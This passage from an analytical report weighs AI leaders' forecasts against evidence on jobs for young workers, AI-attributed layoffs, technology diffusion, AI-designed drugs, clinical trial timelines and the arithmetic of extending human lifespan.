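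Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms in the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and to cut employment by 0.7 per cent. In terms of the accounting example, about half the gain would go into more output and half into fewer staff, which is roughly what an elasticity of 0.5 would produce if firms passed on all their savings. The executives' employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5 per cent. The executives' guess is probably better because they decide how many people to hire, but the change they predict is tiny compared with what Suleyman and Amodei describe. They answered before most of this year's models came out, and may have raised their estimates since.

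The OECD estimates that current AI use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to the growth of multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital can't explain. At the upper figure, output would be about 6 per cent higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. According to Nairametrics, the OECD warns that speeding up individual tasks may not make a whole business more productive if other activities hold it back.

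### Are young workers losing out to AI?

The best evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same US firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, meaning how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with or take over.

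Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the three least exposed groups. Employment at that age in the most exposed groups is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the least exposed groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent. Almost half of the 19 per cent comes from growth in the least exposed groups, so it is not the share of jobs lost.

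Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 per cent. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing them. PYMNTS found a similar pattern among small businesses, which were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising in those where people mainly use it to support their own work.

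Remote work could explain much of this. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that remote work makes junior staff harder to supervise and slower to learn, and so less attractive to hire. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the jobs AI can help with, and the correlation between occupations' rankings on the two measures was 0.77.

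They first tested each explanation separately. By 2025, high exposure to either AI or remote work predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they tested both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that about one in 20 financial analyst hires had shifted from a junior to a senior person, relative to the hiring of carpenters, who can't work from home.

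The timing also favors remote work as the initial cause of the fall in junior hiring. The fall began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*. Research at the US Federal Reserve, reported by Fortune (2026), also found that remote work could account for up to 64 per cent of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), found lower pay for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work and no consistent harm to those in occupations exposed to AI.

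Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work, and that remote work wouldn't predict larger declines where people use AI for automation. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused it. Lambert and Schindler are also cautious. Their data end in 2025, and they compare the hiring of junior and senior staff, so AI could have reduced hiring of both without showing up in their results.

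Remote work probably explains much of the decline up to 2025. AI is a more likely cause of the widening since then, because the models have improved greatly and there is no obvious reason why remote work would have become so much more harmful in its fifth year. The two may also work together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work turned junior jobs into separate, written tasks that a machine could take over more easily.

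Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI fell 11 per cent in 43 months. At the same rate, the total fall would be about 22 per cent by May 2030. Amodei forecast that up to half of entry-level office jobs could disappear by then. Even if AI caused all of the decline so far, the pace would have to increase a great deal to reach half, as it might if agents improve as quickly as the trends in time horizons suggest.

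### Layoffs and rehiring

Companies increasingly cite AI as a reason for cutting jobs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the cuts US employers announce and the reasons they give. It attributed 142,393 cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, about 21 per cent of the total, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), from a German investor site. ConsumerAffairs' *Here’s why it’s so hard to find a job* (2025) puts the count for the same months of 2025 at 54,694. Cuts attributed to AI therefore rose 2.6-fold, while all announced cuts fell by 41 per cent.

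The monthly figures for job cuts attributed to AI are too uneven to show a trend. AI accounted for a record 38,579 cuts in May, according to Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (2026), but for fewer than 20,000 in total from July to October. In November the number jumped to 20,992. The companies blaming AI earlier in the year were mostly in technology, but by November they also included consumer-goods makers and insurers. Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) names Procter & Gamble and Allstate, and quotes Andy Challenger, who sees a possible warning sign that the trend is spreading.

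These numbers count announced cuts, and employers supply the reasons for them. A company has a motive to blame AI, since investors would probably rather hear about automation than weak sales. It might also cut staff to pay for AI before the AI can do their work. The totals are also small for the US economy. AI-attributed cuts averaged about 13,000 a month in 2026, while 181,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in a single week at the end of November. That was the lowest weekly figure since 1969, though the Thanksgiving holiday reduced it somewhat.

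Some companies that turned to AI have gone back to hiring people. Gary Marcus calls this the "Klarna Effect", after the Swedish payments company, which boasted that AI was doing the work of hundreds of customer-service staff but later resumed hiring. Marcus quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some large employers are adding staff again. Some of their executives say they need more people because of AI's costs and limitations, and others want to rehire people after layoffs.

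Such reversals show that managers can overestimate what AI will do, but nobody seems to have counted how often this happens. The Journal also reports that many employers had put off hiring because of economic uncertainty, so some of the new hiring may have nothing to do with AI's failures. A company that dismisses 500 people and rehires 100 has still cut 400 jobs. Stories about layoffs and rehiring may also give a wrong impression of the overall effect. In a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses, 6 per cent of the owners who used AI had cut staff because of it, 5 per cent had added staff and 84 per cent reported no change, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The owners were all graduates of a Goldman Sachs training program, so they may not be typical.

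### The latest employment figures

The United States lost 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment still fell to 4 per cent, its lowest since January 2025, partly because 178,000 people left the labor force. The largest losses were in hotels, restaurants and bars, followed by transport and warehousing, where language models can do little of the work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026) notes that monthly payroll figures are volatile and that, with lower immigration and more retirements, the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady. The economy added an average of 70,000 jobs a month over the year, compared with 9,700 in 2025.

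Finance comes closest to fitting the forecasts. Employment there has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025, according to REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* (2026). Finance firms are among the heaviest users of AI, but they are also sensitive to interest rates, so the decline isn't clear evidence of automation. Employment in professional and business services, which include law and accounting, barely changed in November.

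Amodei said AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. The current rate is far below that, though his deadline is more than three years away. Unemployment is also a slow and indirect measure of automation. Young people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, and data center construction is creating blue-collar jobs that could hide losses in offices. Fortune reports that unemployment among recent graduates was already higher in March, at 5.6 per cent compared with 4.2 per cent overall.

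### Does diffusion take decades?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish three processes: improving AI methods, building useful products, and getting those products adopted. Methods can improve within months, but adoption depends on how fast people, organizations and laws change. Factory owners gained little from electric motors at first, when they put one in place of the old steam engine. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their factories and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous.

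If model quality isn't the main limit on office automation, a much better model in 2027 would do little to speed it up. The slow spread of cloud computing gives this view some support. In 2025, 54.6 per cent of firms in OECD countries used cloud computing and 20.3 per cent used AI, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). Cloud computing has been available since the 2000s and requires much less reorganization than AI agents do, yet almost half of firms still don't use it. The OECD expects about 45 per cent of firms to use AI by the end of the decade.

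The strongest evidence on the other side is the rapid growth of AI companies' revenue. OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Customers wouldn't increase their spending so quickly if they found the products useless. AI also doesn't need the new wiring and buildings that electricity did, because it runs on computers that offices already own. Most adults in large economies have used generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release, while personal computers and the internet took much longer to reach so many people.

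Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the comparison with computers by pointing out that trying a cheap tool is very different from relying on it. The OECD's figures support this, since most adults use AI but few use it daily for work. Revenue is harder for them to explain because it reflects heavy use, but a company can triple its spending on coding agents without automating anything in its legal department. OpenAI's own data show that technical staff use its strongest models more than administrative or sales staff do.

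Both sides could be right about different stages. People and companies are adopting AI tools unusually fast, but reorganizing work around them still seems slow. The "normal technology" view would be harder to defend if agents began reorganizing work themselves, for example by learning a company's procedures and connecting its software without a long project led by people. McKinsey's finding that companies now build some software instead of buying it is an early sign of this, but only in programming, where AI is strongest.

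### What would make Suleyman right by August 2027

Suleyman said that AI would fully automate most tasks people do at a computer. To check this, researchers could take a random sample of these tasks from the professions he named (law, accounting, project management and marketing) and weight each by the working time it took up before automation. A task would count as automated if AI did it from start to finish and the employer used the result after no more than a spot check. He would be right if the automated tasks accounted for more than half of that time.

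For half of office workers' computer work to be fully automated by August 2027, AI use would have to spread to many more firms and replace much more of their work. Suppose that firms employing 60 per cent of office workers used AI by then, about twice the share of all US workers whose firms used it last winter. Those firms would have to fully automate 83 per cent of their computer work to bring the total to half. At present, most firms that use AI don't use it to replace any tasks.

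Suleyman could be right even without large job losses, because firms might keep their staff and produce more. But if AI did half of all computer work, office workers would either produce far more or produce the same amount in far fewer hours, and that increase in output per hour would be obvious in company accounts and national productivity figures. High unemployment alone wouldn't prove him right, since a recession could also cause it. A 90 per cent score on a benchmark or another month in which companies blamed AI for 40,000 job cuts wouldn't prove him right either.

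Suleyman's other claim, that AI will reach human-level performance on most or all professional tasks, is more likely to prove right. If the recent trend on the Remote Labor Index continues, the best agent will do acceptable work on more than half of the projects by March 2027. A fair test would be to give real assignments from law, accounting and marketing firms to both AI and experienced staff, and have clients judge the results without knowing who produced them. If clients rated AI's work at least as highly on most assignments, Suleyman would be right about performance, even if most offices still had people do the work.

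## Could AI cure cancer within ten years?

AI probably won't end cancer by November 2036, the deadline implied by Amodei's video for investors. Human trials of cancer drugs currently take an average of 10.8 years, so even a perfect drug designed today would normally miss that date. For Amodei to be right, AI has to become much better and trials have to run several times faster. He gives reasons to expect both in his 2024 essay.

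### Why Amodei expects a century of progress

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei envisions a "virtual biologist" that does more than analyze data. It also invents methods, chooses experiments, and directs people or laboratory robots to carry them out. His argument depends on how much far more intelligence would speed up biology.

He thinks AI could greatly speed up the small number of discoveries that let scientists measure or change living things precisely, such as gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects also often began as afterthoughts with little money. And since most of these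 discoveries don't depend on one another, many copies of an AI could work on them at once.

This evidence has other explanations. A researcher who has made one great discovery finds it easier to get money and good staff for the next. Amodei also says that the scientific community failed to support promising work for years, as happened with mRNA, and a cleverer scientist might not have got support either. The CRISPR example is stronger, because for much of those 25 years the main thing missing seems to have been the idea.

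The tenfold speed-up, which fits a century of progress into ten years or less, also depends on Amodei's belief that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries. He credits these discoveries with more than half of all progress in biology. Suppose the share is exactly half, and AI makes the discoveries ten times as often while everything else stays the same. If the two kinds of progress add up, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and a century of progress takes 18 years. If every advance needs both kinds of work, the bottleneck formula gives a speed-up of 1.8, and the same progress takes 55 years.

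That is plausible for laboratory work, but Amodei needs a separate argument for human trials. He thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so doctors need a huge study to find out whether it does more good than harm. Treatments that work very well get through faster. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, for example. Amodei expects that a drug could take about a year from start to finish, with many drugs going through at the same time and a few rounds of trial and error.

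He also lists what would hold AI back. Cells, animals and patients respond at their own speed. Good data are often missing, and some systems are too complex to predict. Laws and habits slow progress, and nothing can break the laws of physics. But he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits, for example by building laboratory models that predict what a drug will do in people. His critics mostly accept the list but doubt that AI will overcome the limits within ten years.

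### How far deaths would have to fall

Amodei writes that cancer death rates have dropped about 2 per cent a year for the last few decades, and that ordinary science is therefore already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall as follows:

| Years of progress at 2 per cent a year | Total fall in the death rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18 per cent |
| 50 | 64 per cent |
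| 100 | 87 per cent |
| 148 | 95 per cent |

If AI compressed 50 to 100 years of progress into ten, the death rate would therefore fall by 64 to 87 per cent. That fits "most cancer" but falls short of the 95 per cent that Amodei thinks possible. To reach his figure, AI would have to do better than the compressed century he describes, or the existing decline would have to speed up on its own. He says his list of achievements isn't based on a rigorous method, so the mismatch isn't a serious mistake, but it shows that 95 per cent is the optimistic end of his own argument.

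To fall by 95 per cent in ten years, the cancer death rate would have to fall by 26 per cent a year, thirteen times as fast as it does now. Any delay at the start would require a faster decline later. If new treatments began to reach patients only after seven years, and the death rate kept falling by 2 per cent a year until then, it would have to fall by 61 per cent in each of the remaining three years.

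Amodei also thinks new cases could fall by 95 per cent. That is harder than reducing deaths, because better treatments save patients without preventing anyone from getting cancer. He is excited about highly selective drugs that would attack a cancer at its earliest stage. Healthy people would have to take such drugs, so even uncommon side effects could rule them out. Researchers might also have to wait years to see whether fewer people developed cancer.

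### From a molecule to a medicine

Drug discovery usually starts with a target, typically a protein that plays a part in the disease. Researchers look for a molecule that acts on the target, improve it, and test it on cells and animals before giving it to people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) cites these typical figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States.

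| Trial phase | What it tests | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70 per cent |
| Phase 2 | Whether the drug seems to work, and its side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33 per cent |
| Phase 3 | Whether it beats the alternative, and its safety in a large group | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30 per cent |

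A drug entering phase 1 has a 6 or 7 per cent chance of passing all three phases (the product of the figures in the last column). If it passes, the company applies for approval, and a fast review takes about six months.

*Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review of AI methods, gives a similar figure of 7.9 per cent for the chance of approval. It says developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, with a median of 8.3 years in clinical development. Cancer drugs do worse. Their trials take an average of 10.8 years and cost $671 million, including the cost of failures, and fewer than 5 per cent of the drugs get through all three phases, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

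If AI reduced the time for discovery and animal tests to zero, a typical drug would still need 8.3 years instead of 10 to 15, making the whole process only 1.2 to 1.8 times as fast. Hassabis has suggested that AI could shrink a decade of drug discovery to a few weeks, according to Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*. Even if he is right, most of the wait comes after discovery. A cancer drug that entered trials on the day Anthropic released its video would have less than a one in 20 chance of finishing phase 3, and at the average pace it would do so around September 2037, some ten months after the deadline.

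At least a year and a half of the 8.3 years goes to recruiting patients, planning the next trial, raising money and perhaps waiting for regulators, since the three phases add up to less than seven years even at the upper end of the FDA's ranges. AI could shorten much of this. Constantin (2026) reports in *Can AI cure cancer?* that Anthropic's founders claim the company's work can cut the time it takes to write a trial report "from months to minutes". But faster paperwork doesn't shorten the phases themselves, during which patients are treated and observed.

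AI could also help more drugs pass their trials. If it raised the share of drugs passing phase 1 from 70 to 87.5 per cent and changed nothing else, companies would get a quarter more approved drugs from the same number of trials. If it doubled the share passing phase 2, they would get twice as many. Most of the possible gain is therefore in the later phases, where researchers test whether the drug works.

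### What counts as "AI-designed"

Researchers may use AI to find a target, design a molecule, predict how it will behave in the body, or find a new use for an old drug. There is no agreed rule for how many of these steps must involve AI for a drug to be called "AI-designed", so counts of such drugs differ.

The usual success rates come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues of more than 100 biotech companies built on AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, they counted vaccines, repurposed drugs, and ordinary compounds aimed at a target that AI had found. This broad definition gave them 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015.

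| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Historical average |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 (87.5 per cent) | 40 to 65 per cent |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 (40 per cent) | About 40 per cent |

The samples are very small. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the phase 1 success rate is about 69 to 96 per cent, which just includes the FDA's figure of 70 per cent for all drugs. For phase 2 the interval is about 17 to 69 per cent, so ten drugs are too few to show whether AI has made success much more or much less likely.

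If the phase 1 advantage is real, it may be because AI is already good at designing safe molecules that the body handles well, though no better than people at choosing targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, including its safety and how the body absorbs and removes it, while phase 2 tests the idea that acting on the target will help patients. The advantage may also come from easier projects. Bender and colleagues, whose objection appears in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, note that most AI programs work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely.

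Companies can also influence the figures. Much of the data comes from their own announcements instead of independent registries, and they apply the AI label differently, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* warns. They have an incentive to call promising drugs AI-designed and say nothing about failed ones.

### The drugs closest to approval

No AI-designed drug had full FDA approval by November 2026. AIAIAI.FYI lists three candidates that have reached phase 3 or later. None treats cancer, although cancer accounts for about half of the trials of AI-discovered drugs.

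Rentosertib has the strongest claim to the label. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. The biotech company Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. In a phase 2a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. Existing drugs can only slow the disease, so any improvement is encouraging. But each dose group was small, and 12 weeks is a short time for a disease that lasts years. Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026) describes a phase 3 trial that should address both concerns, with 320 patients and 52 weeks of treatment.

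Rentosertib is also a good test of how much time AI saves. With AI, finding the target and refining the molecule took about 18 months instead of the usual four or five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The drug entered phase 1 in 2021 and phase 3 in September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) quotes the lead investigator as expecting approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 if all goes well. But the trial's registry entry gives October 2029 for the main results, so approval before 2030 seems unlikely. Approval in 2030 would mean about nine years in the clinic, slightly longer than the median for all drugs, so AI apparently saved no time during the trials.

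Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, is much closer to approval. In two phase 3 trials, 69 to 71 per cent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a third, the pill completely cleared the skin of more than 35 per cent of patients, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill that acts on the same protein. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March 2027 as the expected date of the FDA's decision.

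If the FDA approves the drug, many news outlets will probably call it the first AI-designed drug. Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered it, used physics simulations and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a target that scientists already knew. Its head of research says that "first AI-approved drug" isn't the term he would use for a compound identified in 2020. The first approval may be months away by the broad definition, but it is more like four years away if AI must have found both the target and the molecule. The leading candidate under that stricter definition is rentosertib.

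The third candidate is GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma that Generate Biomedicines says it "optimized using AI". Its two phase 3 trials, each planned to enroll 786 people, should produce results in late 2028 or early 2029.

Other candidates have failed. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug didn't get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). The biotech company Recursion reported that its drug REC-994 had only limited effects (*AI in Drug Discovery*). DSP-1181, a compound for obsessive-compulsive disorder, seemed safe in phase 1, but its developers dropped it. More than nine in ten drugs that enter trials fail, so a handful of failures is weak evidence about AI in particular, though it does suggest that AI hasn't yet made failure rare.

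### AlphaFold and a disputed enzyme

Amodei and Hassabis both point to AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence and won its creators a Nobel Prize. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and working out even one by experiment can take a long time. Knowing the shape of a target helps chemists design a molecule that fits it. But the shape doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient or what else the drug will do in the body, and most drugs fail because they don't help patients or because they have harmful effects. Amodei calls AlphaFold a narrow tool in a narrow domain, and uses it only to show that AI can beat decades of careful human work on an important problem in biology.

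His larger claim depends on AI making discoveries like CRISPR. A possible first example came on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, according to Reuters. A research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

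If the group is right, the main idea may have come from people, and the episode is weak evidence that AI can make such discoveries alone. It could still show that AI is a useful collaborator, which is all that "helped" means. An independent reconstruction of what the group told Claude, and when, would best settle who contributed what. A new enzyme is also a long way from a treatment. CRISPR, too, began as a curiosity found in nature, and decades passed before it helped a patient.

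### What drug companies and doctors object to

Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, heard a technology leader claim that AI would cure 90 per cent of human disease within seven years. He calls this "complete BS". According to Mint, he told reporters that Vertex has had about 50 AI companies search its data on 10,000 compounds and that none came up with a working drug.

Fifty failures are good evidence that the AI available to Vertex couldn't discover drugs by itself. They are much weaker evidence about Amodei's forecast, which concerns future AI. The companies were also searching an existing data set, while Amodei's virtual biologist would run its own experiments. Still, if the companies failed because the data lacked the necessary facts about biology, a smarter AI would have failed too unless it first collected those facts.

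Other drug-company leaders express their doubts more politely. Pascal Soriot, who heads AstraZeneca, thinks it is "maybe a little bit of a jump" to say that AI will cure cancer, because disease and biology are complicated. George Yancopoulos, the chief scientist of Regeneron, doubts that AI will cut development from 15 years to five. If trials stay the same, even instant discovery would only cut it to about eight.

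None of them rejects AI, but they dispute the schedule. AstraZeneca uses it to speed up experiments, and another of its executives, Pam Cheng, says it can help shorten development times, according to BioSpace. The critics know far more than Amodei about how drugs fail, but they also have an interest in the view that drug development will keep needing large drug companies. Amodei had an interest too, since Anthropic was selling shares.

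Guzmán reports in *CEO de Anthropic lanza ambiciosa predicción* that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, accepts that AI can help treat cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness but says curing them all in ten years is impossible. "Impossible" is too strong, because the time needed depends partly on how well drugs work and how regulators run trials. If he means that it can't happen with trials as they are now, he is almost certainly right.

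#### Hundreds of diseases

Specialists consider a single cure for cancer close to impossible because the term covers hundreds of subtypes with different biology, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka kansere çare olabilir mi?*. Amodei calls cancer varied and adaptable, and probably the hardest major disease to eliminate. He doesn't predict a single cure for all types.

The variety of cancers still creates a lot of work. If 200 kinds of cancer each needed their own drug, then at a 5 per cent success rate companies would have to start trials of about 4,000 drugs. Phase 1 alone would need between 80,000 and 400,000 volunteers. Millions of AI scientists could design the drugs in parallel, but the number of patients would still limit trials for rare cancers.

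The best reply is that some treatments are methods that doctors can adapt. In CAR-T therapy, they take immune cells out of a patient, reprogram them to attack the cancer, and put them back. It has already largely cured some types of leukemia. Amodei also expects AI to make it cheap to tailor a treatment to the genes of each patient's tumor. This would reduce the number of trials needed only if regulators approved the general method rather than each version.

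#### Toxicity

About a quarter of failures in the middle and late stages of drug development come from safety problems, according to Alex Devereson of the consulting firm McKinsey, quoted in Mint. A drug may affect parts of the body it was not meant to target, and current AI models are poor at predicting this. Devereson complains that investors fund the easiest problems instead of the most important ones.

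Suppose future AI could predict every such effect and design around it. At the FDA's rates, about 9 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 2 pass both phase 2 and phase 3. About 23 of the 91 failures would be due to safety problems. If those 23 drugs became safe and then succeeded at the same rate as the other 77, about 3 more would pass, for a total of 12. A third more successful drugs would be very valuable, but 88 of every 100 would still fail, mostly because they didn't work well enough.

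#### Missing knowledge

A more basic objection is that scientists don't yet know enough about the body for people or AI to choose the right targets. Dave Ricks, the head of Eli Lilly, says the map of biology "is still largely a blank page", and the chemist Rich Law thinks the data exist for less than 1 per cent of it, according to Kalinic's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*. The physician Emilia Javorsky argues that researchers have to measure the basic facts of biology rather than compute them.

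Amodei agrees that data are scarce, especially good data that isolate one effect from thousands of others. He argues that AI would invent better ways to measure, which is reasonable because past tools such as genome sequencing improved measurement. But new tools take time to build and more time to use, so they would have to come early in the ten years for their results to reach patients by the end.

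AI may already be able to find better targets in data that people haven't fully used. The German company Bayer had AI search 100 million patient records in a few days for the five diseases best suited to its gene therapy. Neerav Kaushal, a researcher at Michigan Technological University, told CBS News that knowing where to look matters as much as speed. If he is right, drugs developed with AI should have a phase 2 success rate well above 40 per cent, measured over many more than ten drugs.

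#### Drugs that nobody pays for

Some drugs fail for reasons unrelated to science. In *F Cancer*, Marcus recounts Javorsky's example of tanespimycin, which was hard to produce and had little time left on its patent, so further investment no longer made financial sense. AI could help by making drugs cheaper to develop, but a company still won't run a large trial, even of a good molecule, if it can't expect to earn back the cost.

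### Could trials go much faster?

Ricks calls proof from randomized human trials "the long pole in the tent", and Amodei's schedule depends on shortening it. His point about weak drugs is correct and easy to demonstrate. For a trial that compares the share of patients who survive a year with and without a drug, the number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

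where p₁ and p₂ are the two survival rates. This gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. If a drug raises survival from 50 to 55 per cent, the trial needs about 3,100 patients in total. If it raises survival from 50 to 90 per cent, 34 are enough.

A company can recruit 34 patients far more quickly than 3,100, but it still has to wait a year to see who survives, and longer to see whether the cancer returns. Small trials are also bad at finding rare harms. With 17 people taking the drug, there is an 84 per cent chance that a side effect affecting one patient in a hundred won't appear. Regulators might accept that risk for people who would otherwise die within months, but they would be much less willing to accept it for a drug meant to prevent cancer in healthy people.

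Researchers can avoid some of the wait with surrogate endpoints, early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. In cancer, they often measure whether a tumor shrinks, which can take weeks or months, instead of how long the patient lives. But a drug may shrink tumors without lengthening life. AI might find better surrogates, perhaps in blood tests or scans, but researchers would still have to wait for survival data at least once to check each new one.

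The COVID vaccine trials went quickly partly because everyone wanted them to, but also because the virus was spreading so fast that many people in the placebo groups caught it within months, which soon made the difference between the groups obvious. Cancers develop and return much more slowly, so the vaccine trials are a poor guide to how fast cancer trials could go.

Suppose powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, in line with Amodei's January 2026 estimate, and needs three rounds of trial and error to find treatments for most cancers. That would leave almost nine years until the November 2036 deadline, so each round would have to take less than three years. Even if everything else took no time, cancer trials would have to go nearly four times as fast as they do now, and the last treatments would arrive only at the deadline.

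At Amodei's pace of about a year per drug, the three rounds would finish at the end of 2030. Doctors would then have almost six years to use the results before the deadline, and the death rate would have to fall by about 39 per cent each year to be down 95 per cent by then.

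## Could AI end aging or double the human lifespan?

AI probably won't double the human lifespan by 2036, the end of Amodei's aggressive timeline. Curing a major disease adds only a few years to the average life, so doubling the lifespan would require changing how people age. Researchers have slowed aging in worms and rodents, but nobody has shown that any treatment slows it in people.

Forecasts of much longer lives often confuse three goals. Curing the diseases of old age would save people from cancer or heart disease, but the rest of the body would still wear out at the usual rate. Slowing aging would delay frailty, and an 80-year-old might be as healthy as a 60-year-old is today. Reversing aging would mean repairing damage that has already built up, which someone who is already 80 would need most.

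### Why cures alone add so little

An adult's risk of dying doubles about every 8 years, a pattern called Gompertz's law. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) shows how many of 100,000 newborns would reach each age if death rates stayed at 2024 levels. These figures imply a yearly risk of death of about 0.46 per cent for people in their early fifties and 10 per cent for people in their late eighties, a 22-fold rise in 35 years, or one doubling every 7.8 years.

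If a treatment halved the risk of death at every age, everyone would have the risk of a person 8 years younger, and life expectancy would rise by about 8 years. Each further halving would add about 8 more. Adding 70 years, which would raise American life expectancy from 79 to almost 150, would require 8.75 halvings, which would cut the risk about 430-fold. People in their late eighties would then have to be less than half as likely to die in a given year as Americans aged 15 to 19 are now.

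Curing any single disease would not come close to this. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* puts a newborn's chance of eventually dying of heart disease at 31 per cent, and estimates that eliminating it would add almost 4 years to life expectancy. The formula gives 4.3 years, so it slightly overestimates the gain. For cancer, which kills 22 per cent of people, it gives about 3 years. Eliminating both would add only about 9 years, because a person saved from cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's lungs, brain and immune system.

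Slowing aging is far more powerful because it lengthens the doubling time. The table applies Gompertz's law to the 2024 figures.

| Change | Age that half of today's 30-year-olds would reach |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| Risk of death halves at every age | 90 |
| Risk doubles every 24 years instead of every 8, from age 60 | 98 |
| Risk doubles every 24 years instead of every 8, from age 30 | 150 |

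Aging at a third of the normal speed from early adulthood would lengthen life about as much as a 430-fold cut in the risk of death. If aging stopped at 30, and the risk of death stayed at today's level for that age, people would live another 700 years on average.

### Is 150 "on trend"?

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei argues that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century, so a second doubling, to 150, would be "on trend" for a century of progress that AI compresses into a decade. According to a report reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he said in January 2025 that if people think medicine would double the human lifespan in 100 years anyway, then with AI "we may be able to get that in five to 10 years".

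Life expectancy is an average, so it can rise a long way without anyone living longer than the oldest people did before. Suppose three people in ten die in infancy and the other seven die at 65. Their life expectancy is 45.5. If doctors save the three infants and they also live to 65, it rises to 65. Preventing infant deaths can't raise it any further, so gaining another 20 years would require people to live past 65.

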